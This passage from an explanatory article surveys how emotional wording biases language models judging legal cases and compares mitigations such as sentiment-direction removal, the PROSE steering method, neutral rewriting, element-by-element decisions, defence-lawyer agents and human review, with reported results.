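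The researchers then tested both models with eight "attacks", small changes that should rarely or never affect the answer. Six attacks each masked a different kind of item: a function word, an article, a preposition, an auxiliary verb, a punctuation mark or any single word. The other two removed a paragraph's number or the dot after it. On the human rights cases, Legal-BERT already kept at least 99.5% of its predictions under every attack, and the new model kept at least 99.8%. The hardest test was masking any single word in a contract clause, where Legal-BERT kept 88.7% of its predictions and the new model kept 89.7%.

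None of the attacks targeted emotional words, and the method probably wouldn't remove their influence. The tool looks for grammatical statements, such as "anger spread between them", whether or not they are legally relevant. The formula also doesn't reliably suppress the other words, because attention scores can be negative, and shrinking a negative score toward zero, such as from −2 to −1, gives the word more attention.

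### Removing emotion from the model's internal state

The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found offers a more direct approach. If *d* is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from an activation *h*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The sentiment score of *h*′ is zero. A developer would have to make this change at every token, because a model can store a clause's sentiment at a neutral comma.

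Removing emotional information from a model could seriously distort its judgements where emotion is relevant. In an English murder case, the model might no longer distinguish a calm killing from one committed in terror after a loss of self-control. It could also lose information about the conduct, since Anthropic's "terrified" vector responded to a dangerous dose of medicine as well as to expressions of fear. When Du and colleagues removed the average difference between paired positive and negative texts, most of the difference within each pair remained.

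One compromise would be to remove the direction only while the model decides questions where emotion is irrelevant, such as whether the punch caused the coma, and leave it in place for questions of intent and defences.

Recent experiments on emotion directions have not tested this kind of removal on verdicts. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) used six emotional versions of each event and subtracted the average activation, which cancels the content they share. Adding the resulting vectors made the model express the intended emotion in 91% of tests, but this doesn't show that subtracting a vector would stop the emotion from affecting a judgement. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) studies two small Qwen models and describes a method for cleaning such directions by removing patterns that are also common in neutral text, but cautions that this may discard information about sentiment too.

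The closest legal test, in the second part of Wang and colleagues' study, concerns decisive facts instead of emotion. They took pairs the model judged correctly and averaged the difference in activations between the unsupported and supported versions. Adding a direction based on this difference could correct 71% to 83% of Qwen3-8B's wrong guilty verdicts, but it also weakened correct guilty verdicts on the matching cases.

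Their method, PROSE, tries to limit this damage. It reduces the part of the direction that affects correct guilty verdicts, then makes a small permanent change to the model and penalises any effect on cases the model already judged correctly. The table compares results for Qwen3-8B. The last three columns show results for the cases from another collection.

| Version | Macro-F1 on matched pairs | Accuracy | Unsupported charges upheld | Supported charges rejected |
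|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.6 | 66.9% | 63.0% | 3.3% |
| Trained on pairs | 98.9 | 51.0% | 96.5% | 1.5% |
| PROSE | 91.5 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 13.8% |

PROSE generalised far better than ordinary training on the pairs, but compared with the original model it mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, and accuracy on the new cases rose by only 1.5 points. The penalties were essential. Without them, another model, GLM-4-9B, corrected 99.8% of its wrong guilty verdicts but kept only 2.9% of the matching correct ones, because it was rejecting nearly every charge. A developer who uses such a method against irrelevant anger should use similar penalties to protect cases in which anger or fear is relevant.

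### Rewriting the facts in neutral language

A developer who can't change the model can have another model rewrite the report of the conduct without emotional wording before the first model judges it.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested 18 models on 900 mathematics and science problems, each rewritten in six emotional styles with the quantities unchanged. The emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, while unemotional paraphrases did not. Rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language recovered most of the loss. The loss was larger than Zhao and colleagues found when they added a single emotional sentence, perhaps because the emotion ran through the whole problem.

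The same rewriting models added the emotion and removed it, so they may be less successful at removing emotion from a police officer's prose. Lost information is also easy to detect in math problems, because a program can check that every quantity is still there. This check mattered because one rewriter, at its most emotionally intense setting, preserved the quantities in only 0.2% of problems.

No such check exists for most legal facts. A rewriter that deletes "terrified" from a harassment report may delete evidence of the offence. Changing "attacked viciously" to "attacked" may remove a hint about the force of the attack, while changing it to "attacked repeatedly" adds a claim that the original didn't make.

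The rewriter can also add its own slant. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models that revised essays about self-driving cars increased positive language by 37% to 54% and trust-related language by 17% to 53%. In one example, the model removed a discussion of the cars' drawbacks. A rewriter with this tendency could make Andy's attack sound milder than it was.

Moving emotional statements to a separate list would be safer than deleting them. The list would record whose emotion each statement describes and who reported it. The judging model would receive the list only for questions to which emotion is relevant. Lawyers could compare the list and the neutral report with the original.

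Another option is to have the model judge an angry and a neutral version of each report and average the two log-odds. In the first worked example, anger words added 0.693 to the log-odds and their absence subtracted 0.288. With averaging, the wording adds 0.203 for every report, so two reports that differ only in anger words get the same score. This is a simple form of test-time augmentation, the approach to shortcut removal that Matton and colleagues studied. It requires two judgements per report instead of one, and it works only if the edits leave the described conduct unchanged.

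### Deciding one legal element at a time

A model can choose a charge in several steps, deciding separately whether Andy hit Bob, whether the blow caused the injury, whether Andy intended it and whether he had a defence. It has to quote the passage that supports each answer. A program checks that each quotation appears in the report, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict.

Requiring the model to quote a passage in support of each answer makes some misuses of emotional wording easy to spot. For example, "in his anger" can't support a finding that someone was injured. But a quotation doesn't prove that the quoted passage determined the answer. The model still reads the whole report before answering each question, so a mention of anger could affect how it interprets an ambiguous push.

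A stricter version would give a second model only the quoted passages, but that model might miss context, such as an earlier attack by Bob. Errors also accumulate. If a model decides each of four elements correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 81% of the time.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured what such procedures do to guilty verdicts. They were concerned that case descriptions usually follow the prosecution's account, and did not test emotional wording. In one procedure, the model first extracted the offender, the victim, the act and the mental state. In another, it decided in three stages whether the act met the definition of an offence, whether it was justified and whether the person was responsible. They also added a "defence lawyer", which was the same model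 with instructions to challenge each stage before the final decision. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on edited Chinese cases:

| Procedure | Innocent people judged guilty | Guilty people judged innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Extracted elements | 56.1% | 21.8% |
| Three stages | 17.9% | 78.2% |
| Elements and three stages | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| The same with a defence lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% |

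Asking the question directly did no better than chance, with an average error of 50% across the two columns. Combining the elements with the three stages reduced this to 29%, and the lawyer reduced it to 22%. With the elements and stages alone, the model still convicted more than half of the innocent people. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer", and the model did acquit more guilty people when it was used.

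The lawyer's effect depends heavily on the model. On real Korean judgments, it helped reduce Qwen's rate of wrong convictions from 84.5% to 16.7%, but GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 59.7% to 58.5%. In Andy's case, a defence lawyer could point out that anger doesn't prove assault, but it could also add emotional wording of its own when describing Andy's troubles.

The simplest methods change only the instructions. Asking models to reason step by step did not prevent the loss of accuracy that Dokme and colleagues found in mathematics and science. A developer could also tell the model to consider Andy's feelings only when deciding whether he intended the injury or has a defence that depends on his emotional state. Telling it to ignore emotion altogether would be legally wrong, because emotion can be relevant to those questions. The developer can then use paired edits to test whether the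 instruction works.

### What human reviewers can catch

A lawyer who checks the verdict can notice that the model blamed Andy for Bob's blow with the shovel, that a quotation doesn't support a finding, or that the law makes a killer's fear relevant. But the lawyer can't tell from a single report whether the word "viciously" changed the verdict.

Reviewers read the same emotional text as the model. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced experienced judges more than it influenced GPT-4o. Suppose emotional wording causes 100 wrong verdicts. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would miss 20. If the wording also misleads the reviewer in half of the cases, the reviewer would catch 80% of the other 50, which is 40, and miss 60 in total.

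Reviewers could read the neutral version first and record a verdict before seeing the original or the model's answer. If they change their verdict after reading the original, they would have to name the legal rule that makes the emotion relevant. Someone also needs to check that the neutral version is accurate, though human checkers can miss changes. In the TEMPER study, human annotators missed an altered problem that a language model flagged. They also judged 38% of a small sample of the most intense rewrites equivalent to the originals, while the language model rated none equivalent.

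If lawyers have too many cases to read them all, they could start with those where the model's answer differs between the original and the neutral version. In the earlier test, adding anger words changed the verdict in 70 of 1,000 reports. The model may give the same wrong answer to both versions, so the lawyers would also need to check a random sample of the remaining cases.
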